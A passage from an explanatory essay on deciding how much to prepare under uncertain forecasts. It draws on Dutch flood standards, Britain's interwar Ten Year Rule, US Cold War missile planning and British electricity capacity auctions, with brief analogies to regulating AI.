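This was fortunate, because van Dantzig thought several of his inputs were very rough. He could not improve them in a reasonable time, so he also calculated the height using the least favourable realistic value for all of them at once, and got 6.73 metres. He thought that combination was too pessimistic and settled on roughly 6 metres. He was especially uneasy about the interest rate, and found it hard to see why the safety of later generations should depend so heavily on its value at "a rather haphazardly chosen moment".

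### Why the committee chose a lower dike

The Delta Committee adopted 5 metres, a level it thought the sea had a 1-in-10,000 chance of exceeding in any year. Voorendt explains that it had already reached the same figure by another method. Its engineers estimated how much higher the water could have risen in the 1953 storm with a stronger tide, a worse storm track and other unfavourable conditions, and added the resulting 1.15 metres to the 3.85 metres that the water had reached. The committee also thought the programme affordable, at about 0.5% of national spending.

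On van Dantzig's assumptions, the committee's choice of 5 metres was a mistake. Building 83 centimetres higher, to the textbook's optimum, would have cost about 33 million guilders and saved about 148 million in expected losses. But he had assumed that any water above the critical level would destroy everything behind the dike. The committee thought a dike would often survive a somewhat higher tide, and that a breach would seldom destroy everything. Five metres would be optimal if about one in twelve tides above the critical level led to total loss. Van Dantzig was not persuaded, and said the committee would one day regret setting its standard too low.

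Later evidence supported the committee's view of the damage but not its view of the dikes' strength. Engineers found that water can seep underneath a dike and wash out the sand, so that the dike collapses before the water reaches the top. According to TU Delft, many river dikes designed for a 1-in-1,250 water level had a failure chance of around 1 in 100 a year. The sea-level statistics were much more accurate than the model of the dikes. An engineer's 2014 reanalysis of 150 years of tides put the 1-in-10,000 level at 4.84 metres, only 16 centimetres below the committee's figure.

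Van Dantzig's mathematics also needed correcting. CPB's *Wettelijke veiligheidsnormen tegen overstroming aan herziening toe* (2006), from the Dutch government's economic research bureau, calls his solution "both incomplete and wrong". His solution returned the flood probability to the same level after each round of building. In a growing economy, the same probability means a larger expected loss every year, so the best probability falls over time. *Optimal Strategies for Flood Prevention* gives the corrected answer. Because each project has fixed costs, the cheapest policy is to raise a dike by a large amount, let it become less safe for some decades as the sea rises and the land sinks, and then raise it again.

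### The 2017 standards

In 2008 a second Delta Committee recommended making every standard at least ten times stricter because population and wealth had grown. The estimated cost was €11.5 billion, and the government asked for a cost-benefit analysis. *Economically Efficient Standards to Protect the Netherlands Against Flooding* reports that higher standards were worth the cost in only three regions, and that limiting the increase to those regions saved about €7.8 billion.

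The analysis itself appears in Kind's *Economically efficient flood protection standards for the Netherlands*. Three of the areas it covers show that the size of the possible loss does not settle the standard:

| Area | Damage from a flood in 2050 | Cost of making floods ten times rarer | Best flood probability per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Part of South Holland, near Rotterdam | €75.1 billion | €348 million | 1 in 13,700 |
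| Betuwe, between the Rhine branches | €70.8 billion | €850 million | 1 in 2,700 |
| Zutphen | €6.6 billion | €35 million | 1 in 8,700 |

Zutphen has less than a tenth as much to lose in a flood as the Betuwe, but it should have a stricter standard because it is cheap to protect. Across the country, the ratio of flood damage to the cost of protection closely predicts the best standard.

The result for South Holland is far less strict than van Dantzig's 1 in 125,000, although the country is now much richer. Part of the reason is that the modern analysis uses a discount rate of 5.5% and economic growth of 1.9%, so the discount rate net of growth is 3.6% instead of van Dantzig's 1.5%. In his formula, that change alone multiplies the optimal flood probability by 2.4. The analysts also simulated more than 600 floods instead of assuming total destruction.

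Cost-benefit analysis alone could leave people in a thinly populated area with weak dikes, since there would be little property to save. The law that took effect in 2017 therefore adds a limit on individual risk. Nobody behind a main dike should have more than a 1-in-100,000 chance a year of dying in a flood. Expertise Network for Flood Protection's *Fundamentals of Flood Protection* (2017) converts this into a flood probability:

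highest allowed flood probability = 0.00001 ÷ (chance of dying in a flood × share of people not evacuated)

In a small, deep polder (low land enclosed by dikes), a flood would kill about 10% of the people caught in it. If nobody can leave in time, the dike may fail no more than once in 10,000 years on average. In a large, deep polder, about 1% would die, and the limit is once in 1,000 years, or once in 100 years if nine in ten people can leave. The government compares this limit, which is based on individual risk, with the cost-benefit result and uses the stricter one. The individual-risk limit sets the standard for about a third of the 234 stretches of dike. Six others have stricter standards because a flood there could kill an unusually large number of people.

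The law also gives each stretch of dike an "alert value", a flood probability set lower than the highest one that makes economic sense. When a dike's flood probability rises to this value, the authorities can start planning. Kind estimates that the dike will then take about 20 years to reach the economic limit, roughly as long as large Dutch flood projects take. The deadline for meeting the standards is 2050, and the Delta Programme's *Delta Decision* reports that most of the main defences do not yet comply.

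### From a height to a date

The same reasoning gives a planning percentile for a date. Suppose a government can choose when a safeguard will be ready but does not know when the danger will arrive. Each year that the safeguard is ready before the danger arrives costs a, and each year that the danger is present without the safeguard costs b. Let F be the chance that the danger has arrived by the planned date.

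Postponing readiness by a year saves a if the danger has not arrived, which has a probability of 1 − F. It costs b if the danger has arrived, which has a probability of F. The government should keep postponing as long as the expected saving is larger than the expected cost, and stop when

a(1 − F) = bF, which gives F = a/(a + b)

The best planning percentile is the cost of being a year too early, divided by the sum of that cost and the cost of being a year too late. If an idle year costs €10 million and an unprotected year costs €90 million, the best percentile is the 10th. At that date, waiting another year would, on average, save €9 million (90% of €10 million) and cost €9 million (10% of €90 million).

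| Cost of a year too early : cost of a year too late | Best planning percentile |
|---|---|
| 1 : 1 | 50th (the median) |
| 1 : 3 | 25th |
| 1 : 9 | 10th |
| 1 : 19 | 5th |
| 1 : 99 | 1st |

Operations researchers call this the newsvendor problem, after a seller who must decide how many papers to buy before knowing how many customers will come. It is convenient for planners because the percentile depends only on the two costs. They can therefore agree on the percentile even if they disagree about the forecast. If they agree on the forecast but still disagree about the plan, they can see that the disagreement is about costs. The formula also works when the danger may never arrive, because it only requires comparing one year with the next.

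The formula assumes that every year of lateness costs the same. A government needs a different calculation if it has to pay most of the cost of a safeguard upfront, or if it faces a single irreversible disaster in the first unprotected year. The formula applies most directly to something like a testing laboratory with a steady running cost, and the later worked example uses it for an AI decision of that kind.

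### Hunter's allowance for a wider forecast

When harm accelerates, how uncertain the forecast is matters too. Sea walls are again the clearest example. In *A simple technique for estimating an allowance for uncertain sea-level rise* (2012), the oceanographer John Hunter asked how much higher a wall must be to keep the expected number of floods the same when nobody knows how far the sea will rise.

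Flood frequency grows exponentially as the sea rises. Hunter describes this with a length λ, the rise that makes floods about 2.7 times as frequent. If λ is 0.1 metres, a rise of half a metre makes them 148 times as frequent. Suppose the sea is equally likely to rise by 0.3 or 0.7 metres. Without a higher wall, floods would be 20 or about 1,100 times as frequent, an average of about 560. Keeping the expected frequency at its current level takes a wall 0.63 metres higher. This is more than the average rise of 0.5 metres because, compared with that rise, a 0.7-metre rise adds far more floods than a 0.3-metre rise avoids.

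For a forecast in the shape of a bell curve, with mean m and standard deviation σ, a wall raised by A metres changes the expected number of floods by the factor

exp((m − A)/λ + σ²/(2λ²))

The number stays the same when this factor is 1, so the allowance is

A = m + σ²/(2λ)

Here is the result for a mean rise of 0.5 metres and λ of 0.1 metres:

| Standard deviation (σ) | Allowance | Percentile of the forecast |
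|---|---|---|
| 0.1 m | 0.55 m | 69th |
| 0.2 m | 0.70 m | 84th |
| 0.3 m | 0.95 m | 93rd |

The allowance lies σ/(2λ) standard deviations above the mean, so the right percentile rises as the forecast widens. A planner who always used the 84th percentile would build too low when scientists were very unsure and too high when they were more certain.

This is the expected-value rule again. If sea-level rise is uncertain and costs stay the same, van Dantzig's best flood probability does not change, and the best dike height rises by exactly Hunter's allowance (with λ equal to 1/α). The percentile this allowance corresponds to also depends on local storms. On van Dantzig's curve for Holland, λ is 0.33 metres, and the allowance for the widest forecast in the table is only 0.64 metres, about the 68th percentile. The Met Office now publishes *Hunter-style Sea-Level Rise Allowances* for Britain from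 2040 onwards, while England's planning guidance specifies the same percentiles for every coast.

The same can be true of dates. If each year without a safeguard would do more harm than the year before, a planner should choose an earlier percentile for a wide forecast than for a narrow one. The simple ratio a/(a + b) then gives a percentile that is too late.

### Disputed probabilities, lives and rare disasters

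Choosing a height by expected cost requires probabilities that people accept. Van Dantzig had a long record of tides that few people disputed, but he and his successors had less evidence for other inputs. Kind varied the uncertain inputs 10,000 times and found that the 80% range for a typical standard spans a factor of five, so a best estimate of 1 in 2,000 could be anywhere from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 5,000. The ranking of the regions hardly changed, so the government could still tell where to spend first.

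That much uncertainty is tolerable for heights, since a factor of five changes the height of a dike in Holland by about half a metre. It can matter far more for dates. Forecasters A and B in the earlier example reach a 10% chance of arrival six years apart, and a regulator has no formula for deciding which of them to believe. The ratio of costs is still useful, because it leaves only the forecast to argue about.

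Many people also object to putting a price on lives, and Van Dantzig shared their discomfort. He considered doubling the value of the property to allow for deaths, disruption and the loss of cultural goods, but insisted that the responsible authorities, not scientists, should choose the factor. The modern analysis uses what people say they would pay for safety. If someone would pay €9 a year to cut their risk of dying from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in a million, the implied value of a life is €1 million. Dutch households' answers implied €6 million to €7 million for flood deaths and €2.5 million for road deaths, apparently because people have no control over floods and expect the government to prevent them.

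Any choice of dike height implies a price for the remaining risk, even if nobody states it, because a higher dike would have removed some of that risk. The Dutch approach of using a price for most decisions and setting a limit that no calculation can override is probably better than refusing to name a price. The limit is also a judgement, but people can see it and argue about it.

The hardest problem is that rare disasters can account for much of the average. In the last row of the table for Hunter's allowance, half of the expected floods come from futures in which the sea rises by more than 1.4 metres. The forecast puts the chance of such a rise at about 1 in 740, and scientists know least about the far end of a forecast. Putting a ceiling on the rise helps: with a curve of the same width that cannot go above 1.33 metres, the allowance falls from 0.95 to 0.84 metres. Hunter thought a ceiling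 was realistic because ice can only melt so fast, but the planner then depends on whoever sets it.

Expected cost is also a better guide for an insurer with thousands of similar risks than for a country with one coastline. Kind allows for this by adding 8% to the material damage, assuming the government would compensate victims for three-quarters of their losses. If it paid only half, the addition would be 41%. Even the larger addition would raise a dike in Holland by less than 9 centimetres, so ordinary risk aversion changes the height very little.

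The expected-cost method has a gap for losses from which the country could not recover. Van Dantzig drew a curve in which damage jumps once a flood covers so much land that the rest of the country can't afford to reclaim it, but he could estimate neither the chance of reaching that point nor the loss beyond it. The formula for dates has the same gap. As the cost of being late grows without limit, a/(a + b) shrinks towards zero, and under the rule the government should be ready immediately at any price.

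## Defence planning in Britain and the United States: assuming a late war, assuming a greater threat

Defence planners have no equivalent of the long tide records that Dutch engineers used to estimate the chance of a flood, because an enemy chooses when and how to attack. Losing a war can also do a country so much harm that the Dutch formula for dates gives no useful answer. Britain and the United States each planned around one end of the range of forecasts instead. From 1919 to 1932 Britain assumed that any great war was at least ten years away. In the 1960s the United States checked whether its nuclear forces would be adequate against a Soviet Union stronger than American intelligence agencies expected.

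### Britain's ten years of peace

In August 1919 the British Cabinet told the army, navy and air force to plan their spending on the assumption that the Empire would fight no "great war during the next ten years". This became the Ten Year Rule. It read like a forecast, but Peden (2009), in *Retrenchment and rearmament, 1919–1939*, explains that its purpose was to help the chancellor of the exchequer, Britain's finance minister, make the cuts he needed to balance his budget.

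It was still a reasonable guess. Germany had just lost, and *Grand Strategy*, Gibbs's official history of British rearmament, describes a public that could accept the slaughter of 1914–18 only as the price of ending war for good. The Cabinet also hedged a little. According to Hansard (1924), the parliamentary record, the services still had to allow for expanding their trained units in an emergency. The prime minister's answer in Hansard (1923) confirms that the ten years ran from 1919, so they had an end date.

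In 1928 Winston Churchill, then chancellor, persuaded the Committee of Imperial Defence, which advised the Cabinet, to replace the fixed end date with a rolling assumption that "at any given date there will be no major war for ten years". The minutes of the British Cabinet (1928) set out this wording with two safeguards. The committee would review the assumption every year before the services drew up their budgets, and any department that thought circumstances had changed had a duty to ask for an earlier review. Arthur Balfour, a former prime minister, objected that nobody could ever rule out war for the next ten years.

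A ten-year period that restarts every day suits only a danger that is equally likely every year. If the chance of war is always 3% a year, the average wait is always about 33 years, so it makes sense for the planning date to keep moving back. Even then, the chance of war within ten years is 26%, which the rule treated as zero. If the yearly chance rises, the planning date should move closer, but under the 1928 rule it stayed ten years away until someone persuaded the committee to change it. Unlike the planners of London's flood defences, the committee did not choose measurements and thresholds in advance, so each review depended on the opinions of those present.

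In hindsight, the assumption was true until September 1929, ten years before Britain went to war with Germany, and false after that. Planners could not have detected the change from the rule itself.

### What happened to spending

Most of the fall in spending came early, as Britain sent its wartime army home. *Interwar*, a chapter in a history of the British and Commonwealth armies, reports that army spending fell from £974 million in 1918/19 to £45.4 million in 1922/3. These are its later figures, in millions of pounds:

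| Financial year | Army | Navy | Air force | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1924/5 | 44.8 | 55.6 | 14.3 | 114.7 |
| 1927/8 | 44.2 | 58.1 | 15.2 | 117.4 |
| 1930/1 | 40.2 | 52.6 | 17.8 | 110.5 |
| 1932/3 | 35.9 | 50.0 | 17.1 | 103.0 |
| 1934/5 | 39.7 | 56.6 | 17.6 | 113.9 |
| 1936/7 | 54.8 | 81.1 | 50.1 | 186.1 |
| 1938/9 | 121.4 | 127.3 | 133.8 | 382.5 |

Between 1927/8 and 1932/3 total defence spending fell by 12%. Spending on the army fell by 19% and on the navy by 14%, while spending on the air force rose by 13%. The Great Depression began during those years, so the rule cannot explain the whole fall. As a share of national output, defence spending fell only from 2.9% to 2.7% in 1930/1, then recovered slightly.

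### Why the Cabinet dropped the rule

The 1931 review failed. That spring the head of the army, Sir George Milne, told the committee that Germany, its wartime allies and Italy were forming a bloc that wanted to revise the peace settlement. The committee reaffirmed the rule anyway in June, according to *Disarmament and Rearmament*, a chapter of another official history. A few months later Japan began military operations in Manchuria, and early in 1932 it attacked Shanghai, where Britain had large commercial interests. Britain could not protect them without risking a war it was too weak to fight.

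Within a month the Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the three services, wrote of "the writing on the wall" and asked the government to cancel the rule and start repairing basic defences without waiting for the Geneva disarmament conference. In March 1932 the Cabinet agreed to cancel the rule. It mostly put off the repairs, because it still hoped for an international agreement and did not think the country could afford to rearm during the Depression.

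The government ordered an inquiry in November 1933, after Hitler had come to power and Germany had left the League of Nations. The Defence Requirements Committee, which carried it out, reported in February 1934. It named Germany as the "ultimate potential enemy" and recommended about £71 million of capital spending over five years, roughly half of it for the army. The main gaps were already familiar to ministers:

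- In under three weeks the army could mobilise one infantry division and one cavalry brigade, against six infantry divisions and a cavalry division in 1914.
- A modern cruiser with six-inch guns could outrange the coastal guns at every port in the Empire.
- The air force had still not completed the 52 squadrons planned for home defence in 1923.
- Stocks for defending harbours were so low that a crisis overseas would have stripped Britain of them.

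The army's general staff thought Germany might be ready for war by 1938 or 1939, which proved accurate. Neville Chamberlain, then chancellor, did not believe Germany would be ready within five years. Ministers cut the proposed capital spending by about a third and the army's share by about half, and relied instead on a larger air force to deter an attack.

### How much harm the rule did

The Chiefs of Staff blamed the rule for the gaps, and for decades most historians agreed. Gibbs lists three causes: the rule, the hopeful foreign policy that made it acceptable, and the shortage of money. In the mid-1980s the historian John Ferris showed that the rule had little effect on the services before 1924. *Interwar* goes further and argues that Britain never simply disarmed and that the army, though short of equipment, kept modernising its ideas and training. The shrinking of the arms industry is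 also in dispute. *Whitehall, industrial mobilisation and the private manufacture of armaments*, a doctoral thesis, argues that specialist arms makers lost influence mainly because officials expected ordinary factories to mass-produce weapons in a war, as they had before.

If the services had kept their 1927/8 budgets for the next five years, they would have received about £40 million more than they did. Even if the rule caused every cut, its effect on spending was a little over half the 1934 repair bill and about a tenth of what Britain spent on defence in 1938/9 alone. But spending that £40 million around 1930 might have kept skilled workers and production lines in place, and these could not be replaced quickly later, even with more money.

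Delay after 1932 probably did more damage. When the Cabinet dropped the rule, Britain had about seven and a half years before the war, but ministers did not approve full rearmament until February 1936, with three and a half years left. In 1934/5 the services were still spending less than in 1927/8. Gibbs adds that the first repair plans only tried to finish programmes from the 1920s, which were out of date before work began, and that ministers did not admit this until July 1935.

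Once they did, the lead time was long. *Early Replacement, 1934-1938*, from the official history of war production, describes an air force programme that called for more than 8,000 aircraft in three years. After two years the factories had delivered 4,500, about 3,000 of them from earlier orders. Until 1938 the government also insisted that rearmament should not disrupt normal trade. Waiting had one benefit, because the air force did not want to fill its squadrons with obsolescent aircraft while the Spitfire and other modern types were still in development. Churchill had originally intended something much like this, to keep developing new weapons and hold back mass production until Britain needed it.

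The rule also stopped people from thinking about war in any detail. In 1928 the officials who planned military supplies asked what sort of war they should expect, including whether the ground would be mountainous or flat and the climate hot or cold. *Between the Wars*, a chapter on the wartime economy, reports that the Committee of Imperial Defence could not answer, because the Cabinet had ruled that no great war need be expected. Working out a few plausible wars on paper would have taken very little effort and shortened the lead time later.

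The Political Quarterly compares the rule with Britain's 2010 defence review, which reorganised the forces for conflicts after 2020 and assumed no new conflicts before then. Britain joined the air campaign in Libya in 2011.

### A threat larger than the estimate

American planners in the 1960s began with a standard called assured destruction, which required US nuclear forces to be able to destroy 20 to 25% of the Soviet population and half of Soviet industry even after a Soviet attack. The U.S. State Department's *Editorial Note* on the policy, which draws on a book by the former Pentagon officials Alain Enthoven and K. Wayne Smith, calls these figures a judgement by the defence secretary, Robert McNamara.

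Whether a force met the standard depended on the Soviet weapons it would face. Planners took their forecasts of those weapons from the American intelligence agencies' joint National Intelligence Estimates, which gave a low and a high figure for each future year. Analysts counted the finished and unfinished launch sites visible to satellites, then judged how fast the Soviet Union would keep building. The sites under construction largely determined the forecast for the next year or two, and forecasts for later years depended mostly on judgement.

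The 1965 estimate was 514 to 582 operational Soviet launchers for fiscal year 1968. *Draft Memorandum From Secretary of Defense McNamara to President Johnson* raised this to between 600 and 700.

The greater-than-expected threat went beyond any such range. In a memorandum on forces for fiscal years 1967 to 1971, the Department of Defense asked what would happen if the Soviet Union deployed both missiles that each carried several accurate warheads and a fairly sophisticated defence against incoming missiles. The idea came from recent American progress. If the Soviet Union copied it, a Soviet attack would destroy many more US missiles on the ground, and Soviet defences might stop some of the rest.

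An invented example shows why the two together worried planners. Suppose the United States has 1,000 missiles with one warhead each. In the expected case, 600 survive an attack and all of them get through. In the greater-than-expected case, only 200 survive and the defences stop 150, so 50 get through. If each missile carries three warheads instead, the 200 survivors carry 600 and the defences still stop 150, so 450 get through. Tripling the warheads on the same number of missiles therefore increases the number that get through ninefold.

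The Defense Department made much the same choice. To hedge against the stronger threat, it used its fiscal 1967 budget to speed up Poseidon, a submarine missile that could be in service by the summer of 1970, and to pay for the Minuteman III, a land-based missile with three warheads.

McNamara had seen no evidence of a Soviet programme for multiple warheads, but he warned that it might not appear until about three years before the Soviet Union deployed the weapons in large numbers. Poseidon needed more than four years, so waiting for evidence could have left the United States more than a year late. This was a good reason to start development but a weaker reason to deploy the missiles. By 1967 Poseidon was within three years of being ready, so the government could in principle have paused there and waited for evidence. Instead it began deploying multiple warheads in 1970, three years before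 the Soviet Union first tested its own on a long-range missile.

### Adding up worst cases

The cautious case also shaped the number of missiles. At the start of the Kennedy administration, the government sped up production of Minuteman and the Polaris submarine missile, and retired the vulnerable B-47 bombers partly to pay for them. A former official, recalling these decisions in American Heritage, describes the question of when to stop as a "flat-of-the-curve" argument, meaning that beyond some point each extra warhead destroys little that the others have not. McNamara stopped at 1,000 Minuteman missiles.

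Supporters of a larger force justified it by assuming the worst about many things at once, including the size, reliability and accuracy of the Soviet force and the survival of American missiles. An official comment criticising this reasoning, published by the U.S. State Department, listed six such assumptions, each the worst that the evidence allowed. Even if each was as likely as the expected outcome, which the comment described as too generous, the chance of all six together was 1 in 64, or (½)⁶. The comment then raised the question of how much insurance the country should buy against such an unlikely case.

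The figure of 1 in 64 is correct only if the six assumptions are independent. If Soviet engineers were better than expected, their missiles would probably be both more reliable and more accurate, so the bad outcomes would tend to occur together.

The comment's main point still holds despite this objection, and it applies to any forecast with several uncertain parts. Suppose the size of the threat is the sum of six independent factors with equally wide bell-curve uncertainties. If a planner sets all six at their 90th percentiles, the threat would exceed the resulting total only about once in 1,200 cases, compared with one in ten for a true 90th percentile. To reach the true 90th percentile, the planner should set each factor at about its 70th. If the six factors were perfectly correlated, however, adding their 90th percentiles would give the 90th percentile of the total.

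Britain's flood experts made a similar mistake with their 4.2-metre worst case for the Thames. An AI regulator could repeat it by combining the fastest trend, the earliest expert forecast, the slowest legislature and the worst damage. Each assumption might be defensible, but the percentile of the resulting plan would be unknown.

### What the hedge may have set in motion

In a 1967 speech in San Francisco, McNamara said that a strategic planner must prepare for the worst plausible case rather than the most probable one. By his account, the United States had little evidence of a large Soviet missile force in 1961 but prepared for one anyway, and so ended up with more warheads than it needed. He thought the Soviet Union had probably reacted to the American build-up, and that each side's precautions prompted the other's.

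Multiple warheads are the most plausible example of this. The United States adopted them partly in case the Soviet Union did, and the Soviet Union deployed its own in the mid-1970s. American planners then feared that the new Soviet missiles could destroy most of the Minuteman force in its silos. The greater-than-expected threat also included Soviet missile defences, but American fears about those proved mostly wrong. A network of sites that McNamara thought might be a missile defence turned out to be built to shoot down aircraft, and a 1972 treaty limited missile defences on both sides.

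It is hard to know how much the American decisions caused, since Soviet designers might have developed multiple warheads anyway. The strategist Albert Wohlstetter thought the whole idea of an arms race misleading, and Gray (1982), in *Understanding the Arms Race*, agreed that the term "misleads as much as it informs". But Gray conceded that each country watched the other's weapons programmes almost desperately. It seems fairly safe to say that a hedge may change the forecast it was meant to cover if the other side can see it and cannot distinguish it from a threat. AI forecasts can also alter what they predict, and a government that races to prepare for a rival's AI may speed up the rival's development.

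### Forecasts that ran high and forecasts that ran low

In 1974 Wohlstetter compared 51 official American forecasts of Soviet strategic weapons, most of them from the 1960s, with what the Soviet Union later deployed. The low end of the forecast range was never above the number deployed, the middle was above it twice, and the high end nine times. Planners who used the top of the range as a cautious estimate would therefore usually have prepared for too few weapons.

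Other forecasts from the Cold War erred the opposite way:

| Forecast | Forecast figure | Later figure |
|---|---|---|
| US intelligence, early 1960: Soviet long-range missiles by mid-1961 | 140–200 | 10–25, in a September 1961 estimate |
| US intelligence, 1965: Soviet launchers in fiscal 1968 | 514–582 | About 900 by September 1968 |
| McNamara's revision of the 1965 estimate | 600–700 | About 900 by September 1968 |
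| Team B, 1976: Soviet Backfire bombers by early 1984 | About 500 | 235 |

The first row is the "missile gap", the supposed Soviet lead that John F. Kennedy raised in his 1960 presidential campaign. Analysts knew the Soviet Union could build long-range missiles and assumed it would build them quickly. It deployed only a handful of its clumsy first model and waited for better ones, as satellite photographs eventually showed. In the 1960s, when analysts could count launch sites, they expected the Soviet build-up to level off sooner than it did.

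Wohlstetter's criticism helped bring about Team B, the panels of outside experts that CIA director George H. W. Bush allowed to reassess the agency's evidence in 1976. The best-known panel, led by the historian Richard Pipes, argued that the agency had wrongly assumed Soviet leaders thought as Americans did, and that Soviet leaders meant to be able to fight and win a nuclear war. The panel's criticism was fair in principle, since intentions matter and cannot be inferred from numbers alone. But when the panel found no sign of a new Soviet system for detecting submarines, it suggested that the Soviet Union might already have deployed one secretly. Under that reasoning, finding nothing counts as evidence of a threat, so no observation could lower the estimate.

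*The Window of Vulnerability That Wasn't* (2008), Pavel Podvig's summary of his research on the Soviet build-up, concludes that the United States also seriously overestimated the capability of Soviet missiles in the 1970s. Advocates of new American missiles had predicted a "window of vulnerability" from the early 1980s until those missiles were ready. Podvig argues that even if Soviet missiles had been able to hit American missile silos, the Soviet Union could not have counted on the result of an attack, given the rest of the American arsenal.

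Wohlstetter's finding is compatible with Podvig's, because Wohlstetter found underestimates of the number of Soviet weapons, mostly over one decade, while Podvig found overestimates of how well the weapons worked. It is still worrying that each error seems to have encouraged the next. After the missile gap, forecasters were slow to believe in a large Soviet force, and after a decade of undercounting, outsiders were too quick to believe in a stronger one.

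AI forecasters are now in a similar position, having mostly underestimated progress. The safer correction is to shift a forecast by about the size of its past errors and keep checking it against new results. The 1965 estimate needed raising by more than half, but even an error that large did not justify assuming weapons that nobody could find.

### Planning for two enemies at once

Military staffs can now plan for both the middle and the cautious end. Before an operation, American and NATO intelligence officers list the courses of action open to the enemy and identify the most likely and the most dangerous. The most dangerous is the one that would do the most harm to the mission. Commanders usually build the main plan around the most likely course and prepare a variation, often with a reserve force, for the most dangerous.

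The staff then works out what each course would look like in its early stages. If the enemy would need to bring bridging equipment to a river before attacking across it, the staff arranges to watch the roads that lead there. Sighting the equipment is a trigger for moving the reserve.

This method would have improved both of the older rules. A British planner in 1928 would have kept ten years of peace as the most likely case, but would also have had to describe an early war and list its warning signs. An American planner would have separated the greater-than-expected threat from the estimate and given it its own response, with a test for when to end that response. An AI regulator could likewise use the median date as the main case and an early date as the dangerous one, provided the early date leaves time for the response.

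The method also has weaknesses. The most likely course of action can still have less than an even chance. If the staff gives four courses chances of 40%, 30%, 20% and 10%, the main plan has a 60% chance of being built for the wrong one. The label "most dangerous" has no probability attached, so planners cannot use it to work out how large a reserve to keep, and officers who want a larger force can always imagine a worse enemy. The staff can also only pick cases it has thought of. Testing a plan against hundreds of possible wars, as a RAND study of munitions stocks did, makes it harder to overlook one.

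## Britain's electricity auctions: minimising the largest regret

Britain's electricity planners use a rule that compares both ends of a range of forecasts, whereas defence planners in Britain and the United States each prepared for one end. Each year the government decides how much capacity to buy for a future winter. Capacity means power stations, batteries, imports and other sources that can be relied on when demand peaks. The government buys most of it four years ahead and the rest one year ahead. Nobody knows four years in advance how many new data centres will be running or how cold the winter will be. If the government buys too little, the country may run short of power, and if it buys too much, customers pay for idle equipment.

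The system operator, which keeps supply and demand in balance, recommends an amount. National Grid did this job until the National Energy System Operator (NESO) took over. Both have used minimax regret, which they call "least worst regret".

### Savage's rule

The statistician Leonard Savage set out the rule in 1951. Here is an invented example in millions of pounds, with the harm from any shortage included in the costs. Each regret is an option's cost minus the lowest cost in the same future:

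| Amount bought | Cost if demand is low | Cost if demand is high | Regret if low | Regret if high | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 100 | 400 | 0 | 160 | 160 |
| Medium | 160 | 260 | 60 | 20 | 60 |
| Large | 240 | 240 | 140 | 0 | 140 |

The planner buys the medium amount because its largest regret is the smallest. This choice does not require the planner to estimate how likely high demand is. Under the expected-value rule, the small amount would be the best choice if the chance of low demand were above 70%, so a planner who could not tell whether that chance was 60% or 80% would not know whether to buy it.

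A more pessimistic planner might choose the option whose largest cost is smallest. Here that is the large amount, which saves £20 million if demand is high but wastes £80 million if it is low. Anderson and Zachary (2022), in *Minimax decision rules for planning under uncertainty*, explain why planners tend to prefer to minimise regret. If every option does badly in one future, the largest costs all come from that future, and a tiny advantage there can decide the choice. Regret leaves out costs that are the same for every option. When Anderson and Zachary simulated random problems with three options and two equally likely futures, minimising the largest regret gave average costs about 4% lower than minimising the largest cost.

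### The official calculation

The system operator puts a price on both mistakes. Capacity costs £49 per kilowatt a year, or £49 million per gigawatt (GW), and each megawatt-hour that customers need but don't get counts as a loss of £17,000. For each possible future, the total cost of buying an amount is therefore

(£17,000 × expected shortage in megawatt-hours) + (£49,000 × megawatts bought)

An extra gigawatt always costs the same, but it prevents less and less shortage. Suppose, for illustration, that each extra gigawatt halves the expected shortage, and that the cheapest amount would be 40 GW in the lowest-demand future and 46 GW in the highest. These are the regrets, in millions of pounds a year:

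| Amount bought | Regret if 40 GW was right | Regret if 46 GW was right | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 GW | 0 | 4,160 | 4,160 |
| 42 GW | 45 | 864 | 864 |
| 44 GW | 130 | 114 | 130 |
| 46 GW | 224 | 0 | 224 |

Being 2 GW short costs £114 million, while having 2 GW too many costs £45 million. The best amount is therefore nearer the top of the range than the bottom. The regrets from having too little and too much are equal at about 43.9 GW.

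*Least worst regret analysis for decision making under uncertainty* (Zachary, 2016) describes how this worked for the winter of 2019/20. National Grid's 2015 report considered five main scenarios for the electricity system and 14 variations on them, such as a cold winter or low demand. National Grid left the government's scenario, one of the main five, out of the final analysis to keep its advice independent. It compared 19 amounts of capacity, each just enough to meet the official reliability standard in one of the 19 cases, and recommended 47.9 GW. When Zachary allowed any amount, not just those 19, the answer was 47.8 GW.

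### Where the three-hour standard comes from

The reliability standard allows for an average of three hours a year in which supply falls short of demand. It is a ratio of the same two costs. One more megawatt of capacity costs £49,000 a year and supplies one more megawatt-hour, worth £17,000, in each hour of shortage. It pays for itself if shortages last at least

£49,000 ÷ £17,000 = 2.88 hours a year

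Van Dantzig applied the same reasoning to dikes, where building stops once another metre costs more than it saves. The UK government's *Reliability Standard Methodology* (2013) used slightly different figures, £47,180 and £16,950, and got 2.78 hours, which the government rounded to three.

Both inputs were uncertain. The value of lost supply came from a survey that asked how much compensation people would accept for a power cut, which gave £10,290 per megawatt-hour for households and £35,490 for small businesses. Estimates of the cost of new capacity ran from about £32 to £66 per kilowatt. Depending on which estimates were used, the standard could have been from 0.9 to 6.4 hours.

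The three hours can also include time without blackouts, because a shortage legally starts when the operator takes emergency measures, such as telling power stations to run at maximum output or slightly reducing the voltage. These measures often prevent disconnections. The Panel of Technical Experts (2017), an independent group that checks the operator's analysis for the government, had pointed out that the standard used the cost of blackouts to decide how much to spend on avoiding these milder conditions. If a typical hour of "shortage" harms customers much less than an hour of blackout, the best standard is looser than three hours.

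### What the government buys now

The method is still in use, with the same prices. In May 2026 NESO recommended 41.4 GW for the winter of 2030/31, and the energy minister accepted this in July. He held back 0.5 GW for a later auction and set a target of 40.9 GW for the main one, planned for March 2027 (Shanks, 2026, *Security of Electricity Supply*). CMS's *Capacity Market reset* (2026), a law firm's briefing, confirms that he kept the £49 cost and the three-hour standard.

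These amounts can change before the auction. The operator first recommended 40.1 GW for 2029/30, according to the Panel of Technical Experts' *Report on the NESO Electricity Capacity Report 2025* (2025). By February 2026 the target was 39.4 GW with another 1.0 GW kept back, a total of 40.4 GW, according to the energy department, DESNZ (2026).

The prices in the regret calculation look dated. The Energy UK (2026) summary of the main auction for 2029/30 reports that it cleared at £27.10 per kilowatt a year, little more than half the £49 used in the calculation. At that price, the ratio would give a standard of 1.6 hours. But 44 GW of capacity was competing to supply 39.4 GW, so the price probably reflects a surplus of existing plant more than the cost of building new plant. The lower price is a reason to check the £49, but simply replacing it would be a mistake.

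### Whoever sets the range sets the answer

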